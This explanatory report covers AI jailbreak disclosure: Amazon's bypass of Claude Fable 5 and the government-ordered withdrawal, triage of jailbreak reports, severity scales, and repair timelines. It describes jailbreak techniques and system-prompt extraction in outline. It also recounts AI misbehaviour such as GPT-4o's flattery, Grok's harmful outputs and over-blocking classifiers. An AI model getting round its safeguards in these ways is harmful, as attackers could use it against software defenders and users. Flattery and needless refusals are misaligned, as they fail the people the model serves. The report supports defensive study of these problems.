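Barton-Cooper's warning about a universal jailbreak got only an automated reply from SpaceXAI. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a much narrower bypass of Claude Fable 5. Amazon told Anthropic, but Amazon's chief executive also told the White House. Within days of the researchers' report, the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw the model.

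### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations, for finding and repairing software flaws. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had been among the first companies to receive an earlier Mythos model for this work.

A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government several times about the planned release and heard no objection, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

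By Thursday, Amazon's researchers had got around part of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. It isn't clear why they were testing the safeguards. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). The officials encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and he did so the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model. At least five more companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according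 to Axios, which doesn't name them.

Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. Washington time giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without government approval. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, because US export rules treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off access for everyone. Willison (2026) ran a script that messaged Fable 5 every minute, and at 9:59 p.m. the script got an error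 instead of an answer.

The government apparently intended to take the models offline. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, realised that the letter would do this, he called Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who told him that was the goal, according to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

### When Anthropic first saw the report

Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic" of the bypass before Jassy's call, but give no date. Three days before their article, their colleague Kahn (2026) wrote in *‘Fix this code’* that it was unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic.

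Anthropic's own account also leaves the date open. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the order, the company wrote that the government had given it "only" verbal evidence and that it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis of the order. In an earlier version, which Willison copied, Anthropic wrote that it had reviewed "the report". The company apparently became less sure that it and the government had the same document.

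Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty pioneer who runs the firm Luta Security, wrote in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that Anthropic had privately sent her a third-party research paper and asked for her opinion, and that "nobody expected" an export control. This suggests that Anthropic had the paper before the order, but she doesn't say when she received it.

Amazon probably told Anthropic about the bypass by 11 June, and Anthropic probably had the written report by the following evening. If so, Anthropic's remark about verbal evidence was accurate about what the government had provided, but it could mislead readers into thinking Anthropic had seen nothing in writing. Anthropic had at most three days to act before the order. Neither company has said publicly what Anthropic told Amazon in that time, or whether Anthropic had started working on a fix.

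### Was the bypass serious?

The researchers tested Fable 5 on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then used several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. In one case, according to Anthropic, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

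Anthropic argued that this gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic said that if regulators recalled any company's model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop.

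Moussouris went further and said the behaviour was not a bypass. People who defend software need a model to find flaws, repair them and test the repairs, and she considered this the most valuable thing AI could do for them. She and about 100 other security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, although she said her colleagues hadn't read the paper.

Anthropic chose Moussouris as its reviewer, but she told The Atlantic that the company wasn't paying her. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that her opinion did not calm the administration, where officials regarded her as a "radical Democrat".

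Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises the administration's case, which David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made on X. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a way through the safeguards separating the public model from Mythos's hacking abilities. He said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei had declined. Sacks argued that Anthropic could hardly call the bypass minor if it let people use Mythos's abilities, because Anthropic itself had wanted the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. An official also told Axios that the government had not acted against other companies' models because none of them exceeded the level Mythos had reached.

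Anthropic has the better evidence about the tasks in the report, but those tasks used known or planted flaws. Weaker models' success on them doesn't show how much Fable 5 would find if someone used the same approach on harder, unfamiliar code. Moussouris told the Washington Examiner (2026) that the paper contained no new vulnerabilities in real code, but that isn't reassuring if, as her description suggests, the researchers didn't look for any. A US official said the government also ran its own tests, but the results aren't public.

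Accounts conflict on whether Anthropic refused to act. A person familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic first said it would do nothing because the issue wasn't real. A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the matter. Perhaps both were describing the same conversation, in which Amodei argued that the bypass was minor and officials took this as a no. Anthropic couldn't have repaired the model in 90 minutes, since the eventual fix took more than two weeks. But it could have paused access voluntarily, which a source familiar with the government's thinking said would have prevented the order.

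### Other reasons for the order

The administration may have had reasons to act that had little to do with the report. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites an unnamed source who said officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House hadn't raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic was also suing the Pentagon over an earlier dispute, though Sacks said this had played no part. A developer on better terms with Washington might have kept its model online after an identical report.

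Some commentators, including Hall in a 0DIN article, blamed Pliny's public posts. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* also mentions an unnamed second researcher whose jailbreak claim alarmed officials. But Anthropic names only the Amazon report in its account, and on 12 June it understood that someone had shared just one potential jailbreak with the government. Pliny's posts may have added to the alarm, but the evidence for Amazon's role is much stronger.

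### How access came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic flew to Washington that weekend. By Tuesday 16 June the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. A US official told Axios that Anthropic wanted to show it had already solved the problem, but that the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), judged its changes inadequate. Anthropic made further changes, and the heads of various agencies gradually approved them. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

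The new safety classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Anthropic, and the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers Fable 5's users instead. But Opus 4.8 is one of the models that could already find the flaws in Amazon's report, so the classifier can't do much about the tasks that Amazon demonstrated. It is useful only if the technique also unlocked abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks, and Anthropic says it didn't.

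Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic blocked the technique, but she was right that the model would get worse for them, because the classifier also flags harmless debugging requests more often. In July she was still complaining about "trigger-happy guardrails".

### How the route shaped the response

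If Amazon had told only Anthropic, Anthropic would probably have graded the bypass as minor and kept Fable 5 online. Before the release, the UK AI Security Institute had developed a more impressive jailbreak, which worked in single-message conversations within hours and in longer tasks, where the model acts as an agent, within days. CNAS notes that Anthropic reported this in the model's system card, and no government ordered a recall. The comparison is imperfect, because the institute was testing an unreleased model by agreement and CNAS doesn't say how dangerous the resulting answers were.

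Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) points out that Jassy's warning reached Bessent, a cabinet member who doesn't directly oversee AI testing. Bessent was following Mythos mainly because of the danger hackers might pose to the financial system. Someone who hears about a jailbreak by phone can't rerun it or try it on other models, which a developer's triage staff would do first. CAISI could have done both, but the order came only a day after Jassy's call, and it isn't clear whether any government tests had finished by then.

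The Commerce Department also had few ways to respond. It could use an export control to stop people from using a model, but not to make a classifier more accurate. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", since Congress never designed these powers for AI systems that people use over the internet.

The episode shows that reporting a jailbreak to the government can force a developer to make a repair it considers unnecessary. But a company could also use such a report against a competitor. Amazon is unlikely to have had that motive, because it had a large financial interest in Anthropic's success, though nobody outside the government knows who the other five callers were or what they wanted. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage developers from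 being open with the government about their models.

### The CNAS proposal

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS proposed a standing federal process for handling jailbreaks. CAISI and the NSA would meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. They would also receive reports of new jailbreaks, reproduce them along with variants, test them on many companies' models and grade their severity. They would inform the rest of the government and authorise public disclosure. Depending on the grade, the government would ask for a patch, limit access to people who had proved their identity or, in the most severe cases, cut off public access.

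CNAS would grade each jailbreak on four criteria. The last column of the table is a rough attempt to apply them to the Amazon report.

| Criterion | What it measures | The Amazon report |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | How broadly it works, from a single prompt to several fields | Low to middling: it concerned only the repair of code |
| Depth | Whether it works in a single exchange, a long conversation or extended work as an agent | Low: people did several of the steps by hand |
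| Unlocks | How dangerous the resulting answers are, and whether people could get them elsewhere | Low by Anthropic's tests, but the administration disagreed |
| Diffusion | How many people could obtain or repeat it | High: it took an ordinary request that anyone might type |

Three of the four grades are fairly low and the fourth is high, and CNAS doesn't explain how to combine them. Officials who wanted to act could have cited how easy the technique was, and Anthropic could have cited how little it unlocked. Even so, they would have been arguing about a shared set of test results, which they didn't have on 12 June. The Frontier Model Forum's later severity scale addresses part of this problem.

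Such a process also could not stop a cabinet secretary from acting before the tests were finished. CNAS acknowledges that the process would only inform the government's decisions. To be useful in a case like this one, it would have to deliver an initial grade within hours.

The proposal also gives the government a lot of control over reports. Coordinated disclosure has a deadline, but here officials would authorise publication, and CNAS sets no time limit. The NSA's role is also awkward because the agency spies on foreign computer systems, so it might prefer to keep quiet about a jailbreak that also works on a Chinese company's models. CNAS's process doesn't explicitly include telling the affected developers, although CNAS presumably intends this, since it lists patching as one response.

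Anthropic said on the night of the order that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set by law. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, told CyberScoop that Congress should create a framework for testing and approving the most advanced models.

As of December 2026, the US government doesn't appear to have set up a process like the one CNAS proposed. The nearest thing is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House launched in July. Moussouris describes its job as coordinating scans, validating findings and prioritising repairs across open-source software and critical infrastructure. It deals with flaws in ordinary software, not ways around a model's safeguards. CERT/CC does accept jailbreak reports and warn the affected companies, but CNAS wants agencies to also test each jailbreak on many models and advise on the government's response.

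Anthropic has separately promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to notify it of significant jailbreaks, and to let it test the safeguards built in response. These promises bind only Anthropic. The company also decides which jailbreaks are significant, a question on which it and the government disagreed in June.

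## How do developers separate serious reports from noise?

Amazon's finding reached a cabinet secretary through the company's chief executive, but most reports arrive in a queue with hundreds of others. Someone then has to decide which ones matter. AI developers ask much the same questions about these reports as software companies do, but each question is harder to answer for an AI model.

### One report through triage

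Suppose a security consultant tells Anthropic that Claude Fable 5 wrote code for breaking into a web server when asked in a certain way. Triage staff have to determine whether the report is in scope, whether they can reproduce the failure, whether someone has already reported it, whether the code would really help a criminal, and who should fix the problem.

A software bounty's scope is mostly a list of products and types of flaw. Anthropic's software bounty, whose rules last changed in May 2026, excludes jailbreaks, harmful answers and made-up facts, and directs people who find them to a separate mailbox. Where a jailbreak report belongs depends on what the reporter asked the model. The consultant could also use the HackerOne programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks, but if the same trick had produced instructions for a nerve agent, the report would belong in the invitation-only weapons bounty.

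Staff also have to decide whether Fable 5 should have refused. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign. Writing code that exploits a flaw is "high-risk dual use", which the classifiers should block, so the consultant's report describes a real failure. Finding a flaw is high-risk if other widely available models couldn't easily find it, and low-risk if they could. Staff may therefore have to test several companies' models before they know whether Fable 5 failed.

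Companies also disagree about which reports are in scope. GitHub says many of the prompt injection reports it receives fall under the user's responsibility, because the user chose to give the AI tool the planted text, but OpenAI's public safety programme accepts reports of hijacked agents. GitHub's reasoning fits someone who opens one suspicious file and asks an AI tool about it. It is less convincing for an agent that reads hundreds of files and comments by itself, since the user hasn't really decided to trust each one.

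Next, staff try to reproduce the failure. Anthropic's software bounty pays nothing for reports without enough detail to do this. Even with the exact prompt, staff need 59 tries for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs one time in twenty. Sending a prompt 59 times is easy, but an expert would take much longer to read 59 pieces of code, so a developer would probably have another AI model check the answers. If that model wrongly flags one harmless answer in a hundred, there is a 45% chance that it will raise at least one false alarm in 59 harmless answers, and an expert still has to read whatever it flags. If staff stop after 20 tries without seeing the failure, they can rule out only failure rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence.

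Duplicate reports are easier to recognise in ordinary code, where two reports usually describe the same flaw if one repair removes both. Under its software bounty, Anthropic pays only for the first report it can reproduce, and treats several flaws with one underlying cause as a single find. If it applied that rule strictly to jailbreaks, it might pay only once, because nearly all of them exploit the same weakness: safeguards trained on examples can't anticipate every request. Counting each successful prompt as a separate flaw would be just as unhelpful. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, using combinations of simple public techniques. A developer could reasonably count these as hundreds of flaws or as a handful.

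A practical test of whether two jailbreaks are duplicates is whether the defence against one also stops the other, but the developer learns this only after building the defence. Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Code in May 2026, when it was working on a broad fix for ways around the agent's permission prompts. It warned that it would probably close new reports as duplicates if the fix would cover them. This saves time, but if the fix misses one of the variants, Anthropic will have closed a valid report.

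Staff also have to judge how much harm a failure could cause. An engineer can assess a flaw in a web server by showing what an attacker could do with it, such as read customers' data. To assess the consultant's report, staff need to know whether the code works, whether a criminal could have got it elsewhere, and how much skill the criminal would still need.

Developers can automate some of this work. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes automatic tests that look for the elements a dangerous answer would contain, such as particular steps and numerical values. An answer must score at least 70% to qualify for Mozilla's bounty programme. Registered researchers can run the test themselves before submitting, which should remove many weak reports before staff see them. But people may tailor their submissions to the test, as participants did in Anthropic's first jailbreak bounty.

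0DIN also ranks jailbreaks with a formula that gives 25% of the score to the number of companies affected, 15% to the number of models, 30% to the range of subjects and 30% to the danger of the answers. The consultant's jailbreak works on one company's model, so it would lose much of the 40% for companies and models, however dangerous the code was. This weighting suits 0DIN's catalogue, but a jailbreak of Fable 5 should matter no less to Anthropic if its competitors' models resist it.

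Finally, the report has to reach a team that can fix the problem. In ordinary software, that is usually the team that maintains the faulty code. The consultant's report could belong to the people who train the model, those who run the classifiers, or those who write the product's standing instructions, and the symptom may suggest the wrong team. In 2025, for example, a routing fault was part of the reason Claude seemed less intelligent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they have had to contact people on the right teams personally to draw attention to their findings.

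If the consultant's trick also works on other companies' models, those companies need to deal with it too. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks the reporter to send a separate report to each affected organisation.

### Reports written by AI

Sorting reports takes longer when many of them describe flaws that don't exist. A language model can write a detailed, confident account of such a flaw in minutes and for almost no money, but the recipient may need hours to show that it is wrong.

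The evidence comes from software bounties. In spring 2026 GitHub said that submissions had grown significantly across the industry over the past year, partly because AI and other new tools had made security research easier to start. Some of the growth was legitimate, but GitHub had also seen a sharp rise in reports that showed no real effect on security, including attacks that worked only in theory and problems its rules excluded. Some programmes elsewhere had shut down. The curl project, which maintains a widely used free tool for transferring data, decided to end its bounty in January 2026.

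GitHub kept its bounty but now requires reporters to supply a working demonstration of the attack and check the output of any tool they used. It accepts the use of AI, and says some of the best researchers use it, but objects to long reports padded with AI-generated filler because they bury the finding. A report that leads only to a small improvement now earns company merchandise instead of money.

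This evidently wasn't enough, because two months later GitHub (2026) announced that it would split the bounty into a public programme and an invitation-only one that pays more, starting on 27 July.

| Severity of the flaw | Public programme | Invitation-only programme |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

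GitHub has cut its public rewards to at most half their former amounts at every severity level, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). A critical flaw used to earn $20,000 to $30,000 or more. Researchers qualify for the invitation-only programme by finding one critical flaw, two high-severity flaws, four medium or seven low. Newcomers may send up to four reports while they build a record on HackerOne.

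The limit probably reduces mass-produced reports more than the pay cut does. If a machine-written report has a 1% chance of earning $2,000, each one is worth $20 on average to the sender, a good return for a minute's work. Someone limited to four reports can expect only $80, unless they open more accounts. A newcomer with one real discovery can still report it, though for less money than before.

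GitHub hasn't said how many reports it receives, how many are written by AI or how many are false. Its account is good evidence that triage became harder, but it doesn't show how much of the increase came from AI and how much from more people looking for flaws.

No AI developer appears to have published comparable figures for reports of AI behaviour. The nearest comes from Anthropic's first jailbreak bounty, in which staff set aside about a quarter of the reports. Participants were invited, so the share would presumably be higher for an open inbox. Anthropic also says it may close false or theoretical reports written by AI, but this rule is in its software bounty, which excludes jailbreaks.

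False jailbreak reports should be easier to filter out than false reports of software flaws, because if the reporter includes the prompt, the developer's software can send it to the model and score the answer before anyone reads the report. But AI can produce working jailbreaks in bulk, and filtering out false reports doesn't help developers handle a large number of valid ones. It also doesn't help with a parent's account of what a chatbot told their child, which may not include a prompt to test.

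Developers could have AI sort the rest, but it would miss some serious reports. If 20 of 1,000 reports are serious, a sorter that passes on 90% of the serious reports and 5% of the others would leave staff with 67 to read, including 18 of the serious ones. That is much less to read, and few teams could read all 1,000 carefully anyway. But the two serious reports it misses may well be the strangest, since AI judges tend to do worst on failures they couldn't have found themselves.

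### How Anthropic proposes to grade jailbreaks

After staff remove the noise, they still have to decide which real jailbreaks to deal with first, because they can't eliminate them all. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes a proof that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published in June. The proof shows that no finite set of safeguards can hold against every possible prompt.

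In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using powerful models to secure software. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

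Staff score a jailbreak on four axes, and the total determines the level.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have | Existing tools or weaker models do the same job | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack the technique works on | A single flaw | Many different attacks |
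| Ease of weaponization | How much work it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Anyone can find it online |

Capability gain is about knowledge of hacking, while ease of weaponization is about skill with language models. One jailbreak might take a beginner two minutes to use but produce only what a beginner could have found in a textbook, while another might need an expert in prompting but give a professional hacker something new.

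If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however easy, broad or well known it is. For example, Anthropic gives this grade to a jailbreak that produces a tutorial example of SQL injection, a common attack on website databases, according to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026). A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safeguards across many kinds of attack gets CJS-4. By Anthropic's own tests, the jailbreak in the Amazon report that led to Fable 5 being taken offline would probably get CJS-0, though the administration disputed how much it unlocked.

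The total sets a minimum level, which staff can raise but not lower. They might raise it because one answer is dangerous enough to need a response by itself, because there is no quick way to block the technique, or because the technique becomes much worse when combined with another known flaw.

A jailbreak that a trusted researcher keeps secret scores zero for discoverability, while the same jailbreak posted on X gets the full score. This is reasonable as a measure of immediate danger, but a team that works strictly in order of severity would handle the public one first. A bounty based on the total severity score could pay researchers more for publicising a jailbreak than for reporting it privately. Anthropic's programme for Fable 5 avoids this problem because it doesn't pay for reports.

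### The same answer at two dates

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a free logging tool that many Java programs use. Attackers could take over a server by getting it to record a short piece of text. The flaw became public in December 2021 and caused an emergency across the software industry.

Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking an AI model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, and assumes that no other tool could have found it then. The capability gain would be very large. The same behavior from a present-day model would provide no gain because every security scanner already detects the flaw, so the scoring would stop and the result would be CJS-0.

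If the 2021 technique found only Log4Shell, it would score zero for breadth, and if its discoverer reported it in confidence, it would also score zero for discoverability. It would then earn points only for capability gain and ease of weaponization, which seems too few for a way into servers all over the world. Anthropic allows staff to raise a grade, and its reasons for doing so include a new and critical flaw in widely used software, even if the jailbreak that revealed it is narrow. The final grade in such a case depends more on staff judgement than on the point total.

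Because the baseline moves, a slow team will also give lower grades. Suppose a jailbroken model can find an important new flaw on Monday, and on Thursday another company releases a model that finds it without a jailbreak. Staff who grade the report on Friday will score the capability gain at zero. That score is right for deciding whether to retrain a classifier that weekend, but it would mislead anyone using it to judge how safe the first model had been, since for three days only that model could help attackers find the flaw.

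The score also depends heavily on what counts as an existing tool. If three companies' models could all give the same dangerous help after a jailbreak, each company might cite the other two and score its own failure at zero. The scale would work better if the baseline included only tools that give such help without a jailbreak.

### Objections to the scale

The most common objection is that developers grade their own flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that companies advertise how well their models withstand attack, so admitting to a universal jailbreak damages their reputation. They also say that companies' private standards differ so much that a top-severity flaw at one might barely matter at another. They welcome the CJS scale as a start on making standards more consistent, and want other developers to join in and extend it to other dangerous subjects.

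A shared scale does less to address the conflict of interest. The rule against lowering a grade applies to the total, but Anthropic's own staff choose the four scores behind it, and a zero for capability gain decides the grade by itself. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has graded a jailbreak too low for this reason. If it published the four scores and the tools it used for comparison, outside experts could at least repeat the most important step.

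Software companies also grade their own flaws, and some defend the practice. Many use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw from 0 to 10. curl's *CVSS is dead to us* (2025) explains that the project preferred its own four levels because its developers know the code and how people use it, and believed they could judge severity better than a calculator. The same argument applies to Anthropic, which can run Fable 5 with its safeguards off and search its records for other people using the same technique. But outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's classifiers, so its grades are harder to challenge than those of curl, whose code is public.

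Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, argues that a scale will lack credibility if the companies it rates also own it. It favors an outside owner and considers the security nonprofit OWASP the most natural choice, because OWASP is already developing a scoring system for AI flaws. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that OWASP project, as are representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

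It also criticizes the scale for leaving out where people use the model. A jailbroken customer-service chatbot can say something embarrassing, while a jailbroken agent with control of a company's servers can shut them down. CVSS has a similar weakness, and the American cybersecurity agency CISA no longer uses it to set repair deadlines for other government agencies. Resilient Cyber cites research that found fixing flaws in order of CVSS severity was no better than picking them at random.

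A single grade probably can't reflect how a failure would affect every product, since thousands of companies may build different products on the same model. But the developer could include evidence of whether anyone is already using the technique, which software companies often lack. Requests to a hosted model pass through the developer's own systems, so it can look for the technique there. The CJS scale rates how easily attackers could find a jailbreak but has no axis for whether they already have.

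The scale also can't rank most of what ordinary users report, because its axes measure help with hacking. Applying them to other harms would give perverse results. Other apps could already undress people in photos before Grok did it on X, so Grok's capability gain would have been close to zero and the scoring would have stopped there. The harm came from how many people used it and how publicly they did so. Flattery and encouragement of delusions have no attacker whose gain staff could measure.

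Anthropic called its draft an early version and asked for criticism. The most important development since then is the Frontier Model Forum's November 2026 proposal, which grades jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, according to Ferreira. These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes. A forum of many developers might stop one company from defining severity to suit itself, but its members still make the models that the scale would rate.

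### Who watches the inbox

A scale saves time only if someone applies it promptly. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports to its software bounty, which excludes jailbreaks, within three business days, so a researcher who writes on a Friday night could wait until Wednesday. By comparison, the government order against Fable 5 came three days after the model's release.

When Anthropic brought back Fable 5, it said it was creating a team to monitor "key jailbreak submission channels" 24 hours a day. It hasn't said which channels these are, but they presumably include the new HackerOne programme and perhaps the mailbox for model problems. Anthropic also doesn't appear to have said since then how many people are on the team, what they can do without a manager's approval, or whether the monitoring has begun.

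A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty around the clock takes more than four full-time employees, or at least five once they take holidays. Grok's safety team of two or three people was too small for that. Anthropic has far more people to draw on. In the month before Fable 5's launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It hasn't said how many of the transferred staff stayed.

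Someone on an overnight shift can confirm that a prompt works, but grading its severity is harder. Scoring capability gain requires knowing what professional hackers can already do and trying the same task on other models. Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary defences immediately once it confirms that a jailbreak is in the most severe class, such as one that attackers are already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. Confirming this would require an expert on call as well as somebody reading the inbox.

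Anthropic's promise covers only jailbreaks. If someone reports at night that Claude told a relative to stop taking their medication, Anthropic hasn't promised that anyone will read the message before morning.

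## How fast does a report become a fix, and does the fix last?

Once staff confirm a serious failure, how soon they can stop it depends mostly on which part of the product they have to change. They can edit a model's standing instructions within hours, but retraining the model may take months. Quick repairs tend to be shallow, and some make the product worse for people who did nothing wrong.

### What a developer can change

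A company can switch off a feature in minutes, even if nobody understands the fault. Anthropic switched off all of Fable 5, and Microsoft took a milder step when it limited the length of Bing's conversations. Harmless users lose the feature too, so companies mostly save this for emergencies.

Editing the system prompt is almost as quick, because the company only has to change some text. It works well for correcting manner, such as tone, length or a habit of praising everything. But the model only tends to follow the prompt, and the edit removes none of its knowledge, so it gives weak protection against someone trying to get around it. An instruction that improves one habit can also damage another, as Anthropic found when it told Claude Code to keep its answers short. Outsiders can occasionally check this kind of repair. According to Fortune (2025), Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted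 GPT-4o's system prompt from before and after the flattery episode, and compared the two to see which instructions might have been at fault.

A rollback restores an earlier version of the model. It can fix a failure even if staff don't know the cause, but only if the earlier version didn't have the same problem. It also undoes any improvements the update made. After rolling back GPT-4o, OpenAI said it would also refine its training methods and system prompts and build more guardrails for honesty.

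Retraining a safety classifier has taken from under a day to several weeks in published cases. The developer collects examples the classifier missed, adds harmless requests that look similar, trains the classifier on both and tests it. Retraining suits dangers that a small model can recognise, such as a request for ransomware. It does little about a chatbot that confidently recommends the wrong dose of a medicine, because the answer doesn't resemble prohibited content.

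Only new training changes how the main model tends to behave. Retraining a leading model is so expensive that the safety training in deployed models is often months behind the latest jailbreaks, according to *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025). In the meantime, a developer can block a failure with a classifier and add examples of it to the next model's training data.

### Ten cases with dates

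The table gives the public dates for ten failures, with a dash where there is no public date. The first report is the earliest known complaint, public or private.

| Failure | First report | Developer's awareness | First mitigation | Full fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing chatbot's hostile conversations | Within days of 7 February 2023 | By 15 February | 17 February | — |
| ChatGPT leaking its training data | Early August 2023 | By 30 August | — | — |
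| Two jailbreaks of several companies' chatbots | Early 2025 | 6 March to 8 April, depending on the company | By 25 April at some companies | — |
| GPT-4o's flattery | 25–27 April 2025 | By 27 April | 27 April | 29 April |
| Grok's extremist posts | 7–8 July 2025 | 8 July | 8 July | Within days |
| Three bugs in Claude | By 29 August 2025 | — | 2–4 September | 18 September (planned) |
| Barton-Cooper's jailbreak, as reported to SpaceXAI | October 2025 | — | — | — |
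| Grok undressing people in photos | Late 2025 | By about 4 January 2026 | About 4 January | — |
| Claude Code's decline | Early March 2026 | Early March | 7 April | 20 April |
| Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 | By 11 June 2026 | Probably by 11 June | 12 June | By 30 June |

For GPT-4o, the date of awareness is that Sunday, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that recent updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", CTV News reported.

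Five of the ten failures have at least a rough date for a full fix. In four of those, the company had caused the failure with its own changes, so it could largely undo them once it knew which ones were responsible. OpenAI and xAI identified those changes within days, while Anthropic took weeks to do so for Claude Code. In the fifth failure, the Fable 5 bypass, Anthropic had no safe earlier state to return to, and it took up to 18 days after withdrawing the model to satisfy the government with a new classifier.

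For most of the failures without a date for a full fix, it is harder to say what would count as fixed. ChatGPT's memorised data stayed in the model even after filtering, and in March Grok's owners and a Dutch charity were still arguing in court about whether Grok could undress people in images.

Publicity also seems to matter. xAI acted within a day when Grok posted antisemitic remarks in public, but the same company, under its new name, sent only an automated reply to a private email about chemical weapons. The comparison isn't quite fair, because pausing a bot is much easier than stopping a jailbreak. The ten cases also don't show a typical delay, since companies mostly publish timelines for failures they have repaired.

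### Repairing from a few examples

Much of the research on quick repair assumes that some jailbreaks will always get through. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) examined how much a developer could learn from seeing a jailbreak once. It tested six known jailbreak strategies on GPT-4o and two small open models, each with a classifier that screened incoming requests.

The researchers gave the defences a few successful examples of each attack strategy, sometimes just one. For each strategy, a language model wrote up to a thousand imitations aimed at other forbidden requests. Five kinds of defence learned from these imitations. The researchers then tested them with new attacks that used the same strategies and with altered versions of the strategies that the defences hadn't seen.

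Retraining the classifier worked best. With one example of each strategy, it cut the success rate of the familiar strategies by 99.6% and of the altered versions by 93.6%. Across both tests, 12% of attacks succeeded when the classifier learned only from the original examples, compared with about 1.3% when it also had a thousand imitations of each strategy. Automatically written text-matching rules did well against familiar attacks but much worse against altered ones, which is a reason to distrust a fix that only blocks certain phrases.

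Retraining barely increased how often the classifier refused harmless requests. But the harmless test requests came from the same public collection as the training ones, and the researchers acknowledge that this probably explains part of the result. They also didn't test the defence against attackers who knew how it worked and designed jailbreaks around it.

Peng and colleagues point out that quick repair works better against some dangers than others. If a criminal needs weeks of help from a jailbroken model, a developer that finds the jailbreak on the second day can prevent most of the harm, but repair comes too late if a single answer is enough to cause a disaster.

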